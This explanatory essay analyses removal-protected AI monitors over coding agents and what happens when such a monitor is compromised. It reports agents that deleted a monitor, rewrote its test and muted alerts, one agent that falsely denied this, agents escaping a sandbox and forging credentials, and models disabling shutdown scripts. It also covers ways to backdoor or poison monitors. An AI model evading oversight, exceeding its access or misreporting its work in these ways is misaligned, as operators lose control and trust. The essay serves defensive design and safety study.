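# When an AI monitor protected against removal is itself compromised

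## What a protected monitor is and how its protection can backfire

An AI monitor is a system, usually an AI model itself, that checks what another AI system does and can flag, block or halt it. Companies now run such monitors over coding agents, which are AI programs that write, test and launch software with little human involvement. The operator is the person or organisation responsible for running the agents and the monitor. An agent that can edit software can sometimes edit its own monitor, so operators look for ways to prevent this. Removal protection is any technical, contractual or legal measure meant to make a monitor hard to disable, alter or replace. If the monitor itself comes to serve an adversary, removal protection keeps the compromised monitor in place.

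### The October 2026 incidents

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour. The more serious case dates from 6 October. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra handed the job to a subagent, it loosened this instruction to require monitoring only "as appropriate" to the reference code. The reference code had no monitor, as an OpenAI researcher explained in a post that The Vanguard USA relays from The Verge, and both agents took this as permission to do without one. Their changes removed the monitoring integration and replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required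 the monitor to be absent.

Astra reported the work as finished and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked about the monitor directly, Astra replied that it "did not remove an enabled monitor", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI calls that answer false.

Three days earlier, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, and had been told not to post there. The monitor for that job stalled. While repairing it, the agent applied the instruction to automatic safety alerts too, although its subagent had warned against silencing them. The subagent then emptied the list of people who receive alerts. The monitor kept recording findings, but nobody received them. OpenAI detected each incident on the day it happened, according to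 Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), but no safeguard automatically stopped either run.

OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent that was itself still monitored launched new software with monitoring switched off. An agent can therefore defeat a monitor without deleting it, either by muting its alerts or by moving work somewhere the monitor does not cover. A measure that guards only against deletion would not prevent either.

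The press accounts all draw on OpenAI's report. OpenAI does not claim that the agents set out to escape oversight, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet. There is some evidence that the behaviour also occurs outside OpenAI's October incidents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them. This category covers more than switching off a monitor, and includes agents that merged code without authorisation.

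### What a monitor does

Operators use AI models as monitors because people cannot keep up with the volume of output. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of a reviewer faced with more than 10,000 lines of complex code. It proposes that a second model read the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Models in the study often stated openly that they meant to cheat on a task.

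OpenAI now sells access to models that run under a monitor of this kind. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem. The monitor works asynchronously, alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. A monitor that must approve each action in advance avoids this problem, but it causes delay and has much more power over the operator's work.

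OpenAI's Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, treats the model's own alignment as the main safeguard against harm and monitoring as useful chiefly for the visibility it gives. A compromised monitor that can only report can do limited damage, by failing to report problems or raising false alarms. One that can also block work and shut down machines can do much more damage.

### Kinds of removal protection

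Four parties might want to remove a monitor: the agent it watches, an outside attacker, a single insider, and the operator as a whole. No common measure stops all four from doing so.

| Does the measure keep out... | The watched agent? | An outside attacker? | A single insider? | The operator as a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor runs outside the agent's reach | Yes | Only one who comes in through the agent | Not an administrator of the monitor | No |
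| Agent halts when the monitor is absent | Yes, if the agent cannot edit the check | Prevents unwatched actions, but makes sabotage easier | Same as for an attacker | No, but removal stops the work |
| Spare copies of the monitor | Unless it can reach them all | Unless the attacker can reach them all | Not one who controls how copies start | No |
| Keys split among several people | Yes | Unless the attacker steals enough keys | Yes | Only if outsiders hold some of the keys |
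| Contracts and laws | No | No | Deters | Yes, unless it accepts the penalty |

A monitor is outside the agent's reach when it runs on a separate service, under credentials the agent never holds. OpenAI does this for Codex, its coding agent. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that the monitor sits in the service that processes the model's requests, where an agent can hardly reach it. Evaluations are an easier target because OpenAI does not require the monitor there for weaker models, so a run without one is not in itself a fault. On 16 October, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued voluntary guidance recommending a related arrangement, in which operators route the network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway.

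If the agent is made to halt when the monitor is absent, the monitor can still be removed, but the agent no longer benefits from removing it. Before each action, the machine checks for a recent signal from the monitor and blocks the action if there is none. OpenAI is working on something similar. It plans to require a safety case for monitoring, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short. The check has to be outside the code that the agent edits. On 6 October, the test for the monitor's presence was inside that code, and the migration reversed it. One drawback of halting the agent is that an attacker who only wants to stop the company's work now needs to disable only the monitor.

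If one machine running the monitor fails, a spare copy on another takes over. To guard against any one person misusing their authority, the operator can also split the keys, for example by requiring three of five keyholders to agree before anyone changes or disables the monitor. This is a removal rule, which sets whose agreement is needed to take a monitor out of service. It doesn't bind the operator if all five keyholders are employees, because management can instruct them. If three work for an outside auditor, management cannot act alone.

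Contracts and laws bind only people and organisations. A bank buying software might require the supplier to keep its monitor switched on, but that clause wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the monitor. A company that relies on its model supplier for monitoring is in a similar position to one bound by contract, because someone else controls whether the monitor stays on. OpenAI's documentation offers customers no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. Customers can still avoid these stops, because the system doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, and some other requests produce alerts without an automatic stop.

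### Degrees of removal protection

"Cannot be removed" may mean that removal is impossible, slow, costly or forbidden. Removal is rarely impossible in software, since whoever owns the machines can unplug them. A reviewer of any such design, including the proposed Unfireable Safety Kernel, should ask who exactly cannot remove it, because an administrator may need only two minutes to undo a protection that the agent cannot undo at all.

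Removing a monitor is slow when the rules impose a waiting period or the keyholders need two days to assemble. It is forbidden when a contract or statute prohibits it, even if it is technically easy. In an emergency, engineers must still wait for a time lock to expire, whatever they have discovered. But if removal is only forbidden, a regulator can grant an exemption by phone, and a manager who cannot wait for one can break the rule and face the consequences later.

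Removing a monitor is disruptive when something valuable stops along with it. Sometimes the operator intends this, as when agents are set to halt without the monitor, but it can also happen without anyone deciding it. Suppose engineers start using the monitor's log as their audit record, then let its approval trigger software releases, and later have it issue the temporary passwords that agents need. Each step saves some work. After a few years, nobody can switch the monitor off without stopping releases across the company, though no document describes it as protected. A designer who counts only the deliberate measures, or a reviewer who reads only the security plan, will underestimate how hard the monitor is to remove.

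### Compromised, fooled and mistaken monitors

In a hypothetical company, one monitor oversees all the coding agents. It reads every action they take and can block it. It also holds a credential that lets it halt any machine in the company. Several things can go wrong with the monitor, and they need different remedies.

The monitor may simply be mistaken, for example when it blocks a routine database clean-up because deletion looks destructive. OpenAI's documentation warns of both missed problems and flags on legitimate activity. A fooled monitor also runs as intended, but misleading input leads it to a wrong verdict. For example, an agent adds a comment to its code claiming that the security team has approved an upload, and the monitor lets the upload through. A monitor can also have too little information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new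 Astra model*, OpenAI's model card for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored. A monitor that relies on that reasoning becomes less useful even if nobody has tampered with it. In all these cases, better evidence or better training would improve the verdicts, and there is usually good reason to keep the monitor running in the meantime.

A compromised monitor serves an adversary's aims, or its own, instead of the operator's, so showing it clearer evidence does not help. A monitor can be compromised through poisoning, which is tampering with a model's training data to change what the model learns. For example, an attacker might slip several hundred examples of code that sends passwords to a certain web address into the company's training set, all labelled harmless. The monitor then approves such code no matter who writes it.

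A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The company's monitor might judge every action correctly until an odd string of characters appears in a comment, and then approve any action that comes with it. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, but an insider could also do so by altering the finished model. Poisoning can also leave a general blind spot that needs no trigger.

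Misaligned goals are goals that a model acquired in training and that differ from those its operator intended, so they can compromise a monitor without an attacker. If the company rewarded its monitor during training for drawing few complaints from engineers, the monitor might learn to avoid complaints by approving dangerous work from the teams that complain most. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares the problem to a stock trader whose only goal is to earn more, and who breaks the law and hides the evidence. The trader looks both law-abiding and unusually good at the job. In controlled tests for that study, OpenAI's model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information in 13% of cases before special training and 0.4% after it. The tests did not examine monitors specifically, but a monitor built on a similar model could acquire similar habits.

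### Redundancy and diversity

Whether adding monitors helps when one is bad depends on how the monitors differ. Redundancy means having more monitors than the task needs, so that the system can survive losing one. Diversity means that the monitors differ in model, data, evidence, maker or keyholder in ways that make them less likely to fail together.

Three copies of the invented company's monitor on three servers are redundant but not diverse. They survive a power cut, but not a backdoor in the model, because every copy contains it. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several monitors fail together. Spare copies kept to protect the monitor from removal are a particular problem here, because when engineers shut down the compromised monitor, the failover system starts another with the same backdoor.

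Monitors can also be diverse without being redundant. If one monitor reads only code and a second, from another maker, reads only network traffic, the two are unlikely to share a flaw, but losing either leaves part of the agents' work unmonitored. Monitors that overlap will sometimes disagree, so the operator needs a decision rule to combine their verdicts into one decision to allow or block an action.

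### How protection adds to the harm

Removal protection blocks requests based on who makes them and by what route, however good the reason for removal. If the agents cannot edit the monitor's settings, neither can an engineer who has found the backdoor, unless the engineer has some authority that the agents lack. Designers of other oversight systems have also worried that an overseer could be compromised. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, built a set of AI agents to test models for behaviour such as subverting control measures. They decided against putting one agent in charge of the rest, because that agent might subvert the tests itself, and gave each agent only partial knowledge of the system.

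If the invented company's monitor has a 2% chance of becoming compromised each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The 2% is an illustrative figure, not a measured one, and is unrelated to the 2% of coding sessions mentioned earlier.

The company's exposure is the harm a compromised monitor can do, which grows with the monitor's powers and with how long it stays in place. Suppose the company needs 60 days to discover the compromise. It can then remove an unprotected monitor within a day, but needs another 30 days if it must follow a slow removal rule and renegotiate a contract. The adversary therefore has 61 days without protection and 90 with it, so a steady harm, such as the nightly theft of source code, grows by roughly half. In both cases, most of the harm happens before the company discovers the compromise.

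However, the harm may not be spread evenly over time. A monitor that can halt any machine could do the most harm it is capable of in a minute, before anyone discovers the compromise, and only giving it fewer powers beforehand would have limited that harm. Its credential also works on the machines from which engineers would try to remove it, and a 30-day removal procedure gives whoever controls the monitor 30 days to use that credential.

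## Deciding whether to protect the monitor, and against whom

The argument for protecting a monitor against removal is that agents and people sometimes disable monitors, that losing one is harmful, and that protection prevents the loss. Even if all of this is true, the monitor may be compromised, and protection would then delay its removal. Whether to protect it depends on how often monitors are disabled or compromised, and how much harm each does.

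### Checking the premises

OpenAI's October incidents show that agents sometimes disable monitors, and laboratory tests support this. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) cites a test by Palisade Research in which leading reasoning models disabled a shutdown script to keep running, some of them despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. However, the testers set out to see whether a model would resist, so an operator can't use their results to predict how many removals to expect in a year. It can get a better estimate by counting the times its own monitor was off and noting who or what turned it off. Some of the causes will probably be human, such as an engineer who switches the monitor off to meet a deadline and forgets to turn it back on.

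A day without the monitor allows whatever harm it would have prevented that day. That harm is large if the agents can delete customer data and the monitor has to approve each deletion, but much smaller if the monitor only writes reports that somebody reads weekly. If the agents halt whenever the monitor is absent, they lose a day of work but take no unmonitored actions.

Protection also prevents only the kinds of removal it covers, as the muted alerts at OpenAI showed. A designer who claims that a measure stops nine in ten removals should be able to list the ways to defeat the monitor and say which ones the measure doesn't stop.

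The chance that the monitor is compromised is the hardest number to estimate. It isn't zero, since attackers have hijacked LoJack, an anti-theft program designed to survive removal, and a monitor can have misaligned goals without being attacked. The designer has considerable control over how much protection delays a correction, because a protective measure delays only the people it restricts.

### The trade-off in numbers

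Suppose an unprotected monitor is wrongly removed once every five years on average, and each removal leaves the agents unmonitored for 5 days. That averages 1 unmonitored day a year. If protection reduces wrongful removals to one every 50 years, the average falls to 0.1 days, so protection prevents 0.9 unmonitored days a year.

Suppose also that the monitor has a 2% chance of becoming compromised each year. Once the operator discovers the compromise, removing the monitor takes 1 day if it is unprotected and 60 days if it is protected. Protection therefore adds an average of 0.02 × 59 = 1.18 days a year under a monitor that the operator knows is compromised. If each of those days is as bad as *m* unmonitored days, the added harm equals 1.18*m* unmonitored days a year. Protection is worthwhile only if 1.18*m* is less than 0.9, so *m* must be below about 0.76.

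With other numbers, the limit on *m* is:

(wrongful removals prevented per year × unmonitored days per removal) ÷ (yearly chance of compromise × extra days needed to remove the monitor)

The table keeps the gain at 0.9 days and varies the other two quantities. Protection is worthwhile when *m* is below the figure shown.

| Days to remove the monitor after discovery | 0.5% yearly chance of compromise | 2% chance | 10% chance |
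|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.1 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 30 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

All of these figures are illustrative. But an operator who doesn't know whether the chance of compromise is 0.5% or 10% can still shorten the removal time. If the chance is 2%, cutting the removal time from 60 days to 7 raises the limit from 0.76 to 7.5.

The calculation leaves out the time before discovery because the adversary has that time with or without protection. This holds only if the protected monitor is as easy to inspect as an unprotected one. If protection also prevents engineers from examining the model, and discovery takes 30 days longer as a result, the loss from protection rises by another 0.6*m*. The limit then drops from 7.5 to 1.25, even if removal takes only 7 days.

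Protecting the monitor brings small gains by preventing five-day gaps, but about once in fifty years it leaves an adversary in place for 59 extra days. A company that could not survive those 59 days should not protect its monitor in this way, even if the gains outweigh the losses on average.

### How bad a day under a compromised monitor is

A compromised monitor can still be better than none, which would put *m* below 1, because *m* describes the days after discovery, when the operator knows not to trust the monitor. If the monitor only reports, engineers can ignore its all-clears and check the riskiest work themselves. A monitor with a backdoor also still catches ordinary mistakes that come without the trigger, so *m* could be 0.3 or less.

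If the monitor can act, *m* may be far above 1. For example, if its approval automatically releases software and the protection covers that link too, the engineers cannot stop the releases even though they know the approvals are worthless. A monitor that reads all the company's code can also keep sending it to the adversary while the lawyers renegotiate the contract. Once the adversary learns that the compromise has been discovered, it no longer has a reason to stay hidden, so the days after the discovery may be worse than the days before.

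A constant daily rate is misleading for a monitor that can halt every machine at once. Removing such a monitor in 7 days would be hardly better than removing it in 60, and the limit of 7.5 would be falsely reassuring. An operator that has not already taken that power away needs a way to cut the monitor off within minutes.

### Monitors that nobody can correct

Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, explores a protected monitor for the whole world, a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers. It would hold back the creation of vastly more intelligent machines, either forever or until people understood how to create them well. An earlier essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), describes such a system as having a strong inhibition against changing its own goals and a mandate to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to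 pursue them. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel's reasons resemble those for protecting a company's monitor. He argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch themselves. He also expects a Nanny to be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably brings about a good future. He gives the Nanny a deadline because he considers permanent restraint undesirable.

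Goertzel considers the objection that people who discover a mistake in the Nanny's goals won't be able to fix it. He proposes giving it a further goal of being open to suggestions that it has misread its other goals. He admits that the Nanny could misread this goal too, but says the real question is whether building it is better than the alternatives. One alternative is a Nanny that people can remove. Under Goertzel's safeguard, the system that may be faulty decides whether to accept the correction, and a compromised monitor would have good reason to reject it.

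According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggest that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making any advanced AI reliably friendly to people. A company faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If its engineers could verify a monitor's goals well enough to make it permanent, they could perhaps verify the agents' goals too, and would then need the monitor less. One possible answer is that a monitor has a narrower job and can be simpler, but this helps only if the designer keeps it simple.

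Protection can make a flaw permanent even if the monitor isn't trying to preserve itself. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable. Computers could store complex values digitally, correct copying errors and spread the copies across many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them. Error correction preserves flawed values just as well as good ones. Suppose a company keeps five copies of its monitor, all with the same backdoor, and a program that restores any copy that differs from the rest. When an engineer removes the backdoor from one copy, the program detects the difference and restores it.

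ARCHES, a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, warns about AI systems that stop humans from correcting their code. The restoring program has this effect even though it is not intelligent. A designer who uses spare copies therefore needs a way to change them all together, and an attacker who finds it can use it too.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues approach the problem through the system's own motives. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system must at least tolerate its creators' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve its creators' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

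A simple model shows why this is hard to achieve. An agent acts, the programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The designers reward the agent for its task if the programmers don't press the button, and for shutting down if they do. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can expect 6 points. If misleading the programmers lowers the task reward to 9 but reduces the chance of a press to 10%, the agent can expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 points, so it scores higher on average by deceiving them.

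Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 points creates the opposite problem, because the agent gains by provoking somebody into pressing the button. If both outcomes are worth 10, the agent only loses points by interfering in either direction. Soares and colleagues explore this kind of indifference but found no design that met all five of their conditions. Those conditions require the agent to shut down when somebody presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its task. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by these conditions.

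A monitor's training should not give it an incentive to stay in service. Rewarding it for uptime, for example, also rewards it for avoiding removal. Any protection against removal should come from external locks that people control. Even then, the operator can't rely on a compromised monitor to accept removal, since whatever corrupted its verdicts may also have corrupted its corrigibility.

Soares and colleagues also think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a sufficiently intelligent one may find a way around the restraint. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to resist. But companies already run agents whose incentives nobody can guarantee, so protecting monitors against those agents is useful even if the protection eventually fails.

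### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel make this case in their June 2026 paper. Their kernel is meant to make an agent correctable through the way the operator deploys it, whatever the agent's own incentives are. Both work for ARYA Labs, which makes the kernel, so the paper is a company's account of tests on its own product. The code is public.

The kernel is a program that decides whether an agent may carry out an action. It applies rules set by the operator and does not rely on an AI model's judgement. Two of the design's four properties limit what the agent can do to the kernel. The kernel runs as a separate process whose code, settings and stored data the agent cannot write to, and every consequential action has to pass through the kernel before it takes effect. Dobrin and Chmiel contrast this with products from Galileo and Microsoft, in which the agent's own software calls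 the control, so a compromised agent can avoid the call.

The third property is that the kernel fails closed, so an action does not go ahead if the kernel is unreachable or its reply doesn't verify. The agent will not start without the kernel, and it halts consequential actions if the kernel stays unreachable for too long. Finally, every action the kernel allows leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can verify.

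The kernel signs each log entry with its own key. The chain of entries also needs a signature from an operator key, which the kernel does not hold. Anyone with the operator's public key can use the policy and the request to work out what the kernel should have decided, then compare that with its actual decision. This comparison would expose a compromised kernel that started approving everything.

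The log would be less useful for checking an AI monitor. An outsider can recompute the kernel's decisions because they follow from explicit rules, but a model's verdicts don't, and rerunning a backdoored model will only reproduce the bad verdict. Even for the kernel, the log covers only allowed actions, so recomputing its decisions would not reveal legitimate work that it wrongly blocked. A separate check confirms that the running kernel matches the version the operator signed, which exposes a substituted program but not a flaw already in the signed version.

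The operator also has a kill switch, a ceiling on how much the agent may do on its own. When the ceiling is zero, the kernel refuses every change the agent proposes. ARYA Labs tested this on a replica of its own production system, an AI that modifies its own components, and gave the replica the objective of escaping. The replica attempted 1,000 modifications, and the kernel refused all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the ceiling at zero, the kernel refused another 300 modifications, including 91 harmless ones.

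The company found no successful bypass in a further 6,240 authorisation requests, which included forged and replayed permissions. It also used a model checker, a program that examines every possible input, to verify one small function, which decides whether requests may proceed after the kernel has been failing. It tested permission signing, the log and policy evaluation, but did not prove them correct.

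Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their results cover only the kinds of attack they tried, that no outside team has yet attacked a live deployment, and that their tests assumed the adversary could not read the operator's signing key. The company's move from an earlier version, written in another programming language, is another reason for caution. After the move, a full comparison of the two versions against the live system found nine differences that sampled checks had missed.

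### Irremovable for the agent, removable for the operator

The kernel suggests a way to answer the objection that protection delays correction, which is to stop the agent from removing the monitor but leave the operator free to do so. Suppose agents cause half of the 0.20 wrongful removals a year, people cause the rest, and a lock that binds only agents prevents 90% of the agents' removals. The total falls to 0.11, which saves 0.45 unmonitored days a year. An engineer can still remove a compromised monitor in one day, so the lock adds no delay and the saving holds for any value of *m*. Binding people as well would save 0.9 days in total but add delay equivalent to 1.18*m* unmonitored days, so it is better only if *m* is below about 0.38.

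This is a strong reply and the right starting point for most companies, but it depends on the agent and the operator being separate, which they often aren't in practice. Agents work with engineers' credentials, write scripts that engineers run, and act on engineers' loosely worded instructions. If an agent obtains the operator's key, or persuades someone to use it, the lock treats the agent as the operator. ARYA Labs excluded key theft from its tests, so its clean results don't show whether the lock withstands it.

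People can misuse the key as well. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their design does not stop an operator from signing a malicious policy or issuing a rogue permission. Outsiders who hold the public key can detect this only after the action has happened. Preventing it would require several people to approve each use of the key, a control the company has prototyped but not put into production.

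The reply also assumes that the operator can use its freedom in practice. The kernel's kill switch works through the kernel's own decisions, so the operator can't rely on it if the kernel is compromised. The operator would have to shut the kernel down, which would halt every agent that depends on it. If the company can't do without its agents and needs 21 days to install a replacement, it will be tempted to leave the compromised monitor running until then. Those 20 extra days add an average of 0.4*m* a year to the losses, and the lock that bound only agents is now worthwhile only if *m* is below about 1.1.

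The operator has no such freedom against a monitor that can halt the machines engineers would use to remove it, as the invented company's monitor can. A monitor is removable by the operator only if the monitor does not control the machines and credentials needed to remove it.

### Binding the operator as well

Some people outside a company may want the monitor protected against the company itself. They may trust the current managers to keep it running, but not their successors, or not the same managers once the monitor starts blocking something profitable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between states, namely how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Promises may not be enough, partly because leaders and their aims can change.

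A safeguard can bind a person without binding their organisation. For example, Patell and Guest note that the locks on nuclear weapons limit an individual's ability to launch one, but not the ability of the military as a whole. They also consider more speculative devices for binding a state, including one that would automatically lock or destroy key assets if the state launched a first strike. Its designers would have to decide whether to include an override. An override might let a powerful state escape the penalty, but Patell and Guest warn that without one there may be room for "disastrous false positives".

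The same dilemma applies to a monitor that binds its operator. If the operator can remove the monitor by declaring it compromised, the operator can also make that claim when the monitor is merely inconvenient. If the operator has no such power, a monitor that really is compromised stays in place. Someone other than the operator therefore has to judge the claim quickly enough for removal to help, which is a reason to split the removal keys between the company and outsiders.

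The law offers little guidance on who that should be. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI systems, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that people can halt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each site where someone could halt it.

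Such a duty would be a reason to keep a monitor working and to protect it from the agents, because a monitor that can block agents is one of the means of stopping them. But an AI monitor is also a system that somebody may need to stop, so protection that nobody can remove would defeat the duty's purpose.

Perez uses an escalator's stop button to show that a stop can fail in opposite ways. In February 2026, a man died after being caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. But anyone can also press the button without cause, and a sudden stop can injure riders. Similarly, making a monitor easier to remove lowers the risk that a bad one stays in place, but it also makes losing a good one more likely. A regulator that orders a company to keep its monitor on should therefore say who may order it off,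 and on what evidence.

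## Tracing how the monitor could be taken over and what the attacker would gain

Taking a monitor out of service achieves little if the replacement has the same flaw. If an attacker altered the program that runs the monitor, engineers may be able to install a clean copy within hours. If the flaw is in the model itself, the clean program will load the same flawed model, so someone has to train a new one. A designer should work out which repair each kind of compromise would need, and whether the planned protection against removal would block that repair.

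### Points of entry and their cures

Engineers can repair a compromised monitor by restarting it, reinstalling it from a stored copy, retraining its model or replacing its keys. They can also rebuild it on a different base model, the general-purpose model that a developer trains further to make a monitor.

| Point of entry | Cure that works | Cure that leaves the flaw in place | Protection that can block the cure |
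|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove the poisoned data and retrain from a model that never saw it | Restart or reinstall | A lock on the approved model version |
| Base model | Rebuild on a different base model | Retrain on the same base model | A contract or certificate that names the model |
| Written rules | Correct the rules, and retrain if the model learned from them | Reinstall with the altered rules | A requirement that every keyholder approve a rule change |
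| Surrounding code | Reinstall from a trusted copy and close the gap the attacker used | Retrain | Tamper protection or a removal password |
| Update channel | Reinstall a known good version from another source and replace the signing keys | Reinstall through the same channel | Forced updates or a ban on older versions |
| Keys | Replace all the keys, then undo whatever the thief changed | Restart, reinstall or retrain | Keys fixed in hardware, or too few keyholders to approve new ones |
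| Goals acquired in training | Retrain from an earlier model with different rewards, or change the base model | Restart or reinstall | A lock on the approved model version, and perhaps resistance by the monitor |

A restart cures none of these, because it removes only changes that exist in the running program's memory.

Contractors, employees and AI agents may all handle a monitor's training data, and any of them could poison it. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a paper affiliated with Anthropic, found that a little poisoned data can put a backdoor into a safety classifier with little visible loss of robustness. The paper suggests that AI companies restrict access to training data. An operator should also keep dated copies, so that engineers who can't find the poisoned examples can go back to a version from before the attacker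 had access.

Retraining may not help if the base model already contains the flaw. The monitor's developer often has no access to the data another company used to train the base model. Bowers and colleagues studied only the later stage of training, so their results don't show how easily an attacker could reach a monitor through its base model. If a regulator has certified the monitor with one named model, the operator may need a new certificate before switching models.

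Some developers write rules for what a classifier should block and have an AI model turn them into training examples. Bowers and colleagues took their data from a project of this kind. Suppose the invented company's rules forbid code that sends passwords outside the company, and an insider adds an exception for system tests. The AI model then writes hundreds of examples in which test code sends out passwords, all labelled harmless. A reviewer who compares the labels with the rules will find no mistakes, because the labels correctly follow the altered rules.

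The surrounding code passes each action to the model and carries out the model's decision. If an attacker changes this code, an action may go ahead even though the model correctly rejected it. Engineers who test the model separately would find nothing wrong with it. Reinstalling the code could fix the problem in an afternoon, while retraining the model would take weeks and leave the problem in place.

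### Hijacked updates and leftover keys

An attacker who controls the update channel can deliver a hostile monitor to customers as a genuine new version. In March 2026 attackers did this with Trivy, Aqua Security's program for scanning software for security flaws. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious release and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related component to malicious code. This code stole passwords and keys and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours, but a customer who reinstalled the program during that time could have received the malicious release.

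GitHub hosts Trivy's code and can mark a release as immutable, which prevents later changes whether the release is legitimate or malicious. The attackers may have deliberately used this feature to lock in their malicious versions. Aqua Security also credits the feature with protecting the one label that the attackers left alone, although the company notes that changing that label might have drawn attention.

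Aqua Security found no sign that the attack had affected its commercial products. The company builds them separately and adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review. An operator could delay updates to its monitor in the same way, but this would also delay urgent corrections. The operator would then need a faster route for those corrections, which an attacker would also try to use.

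The attackers had first stolen a Trivy credential in late February. The team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. According to OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, the team also did not revoke the old credentials all at once. The attackers could therefore have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. They returned on 22 March, three days after the team removed the malicious release, and published two more malicious ones.

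Replacing stolen keys is harder if the operator has divided control among several keyholders. If three of five keyholders must approve every change, including new keys, a thief who steals three keys can change the monitor, and the holders of the other two cannot approve replacements. The operator needs another way to cancel stolen keys, and it must be at least as well protected as the keys.

Keys can also remain in places nobody has thought to clean. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found that earlier agents had left material for forging credentials in a shared software store, and used it to regain administrator access to the store. Because they could forge new credentials at any time, they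 didn't need to keep a hidden program there, and a search for one could have found nothing.

A thorough rebuild can also fail because the software still contains flaws that nobody has found. OpenAI had taken the same store offline on 5 July after an earlier break-in, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness that the agents had used. On 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw that OpenAI had not known about. The store was not a monitor, but rebuilding a monitor from its existing software would carry the same risk.

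The incident also shows how a model can acquire unwanted behaviour without an outside attacker. During training, one agent exploited a weakness to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and received a reward for the result. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as one training run went on. Reinstalling a model trained this way would restore the behaviour. OpenAI stopped all use and training of the model mainly responsible and of the models derived from it. A monitor built on one of those derivatives might need a different base model even if its own training data were clean.

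### Privileges and trust

An attacker who takes over a monitor gains its privileges, its persistence, its exemption from inspection and the trust people place in its verdicts. Someone who broke into an ordinary program would have to acquire these separately.

A monitor has to see the work it checks, so a compromised one can copy source code, customer data and any passwords that pass through it. The closest established counterparts are endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems, which companies install on computers to spot and stop attacks. *EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can use an EDR system to run commands, copy out data and gather information for moving to other machines. The system looks like a legitimate program and communicates with addresses that the company trusts. The paper also shows that defenders can detect and stop this kind of misuse.

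An attacker who can get a monitor's credentials may not need to take over the monitor itself. On 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the test environment. Less than three hours later, agents there read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials belonging to the tool. OpenAI's timeline records no use of those credentials against the tool, and what an attacker could do with them would depend on how the tool works. A monitor's credentials should not be kept in the same store as those of the systems it watches, because one break-in would expose both.

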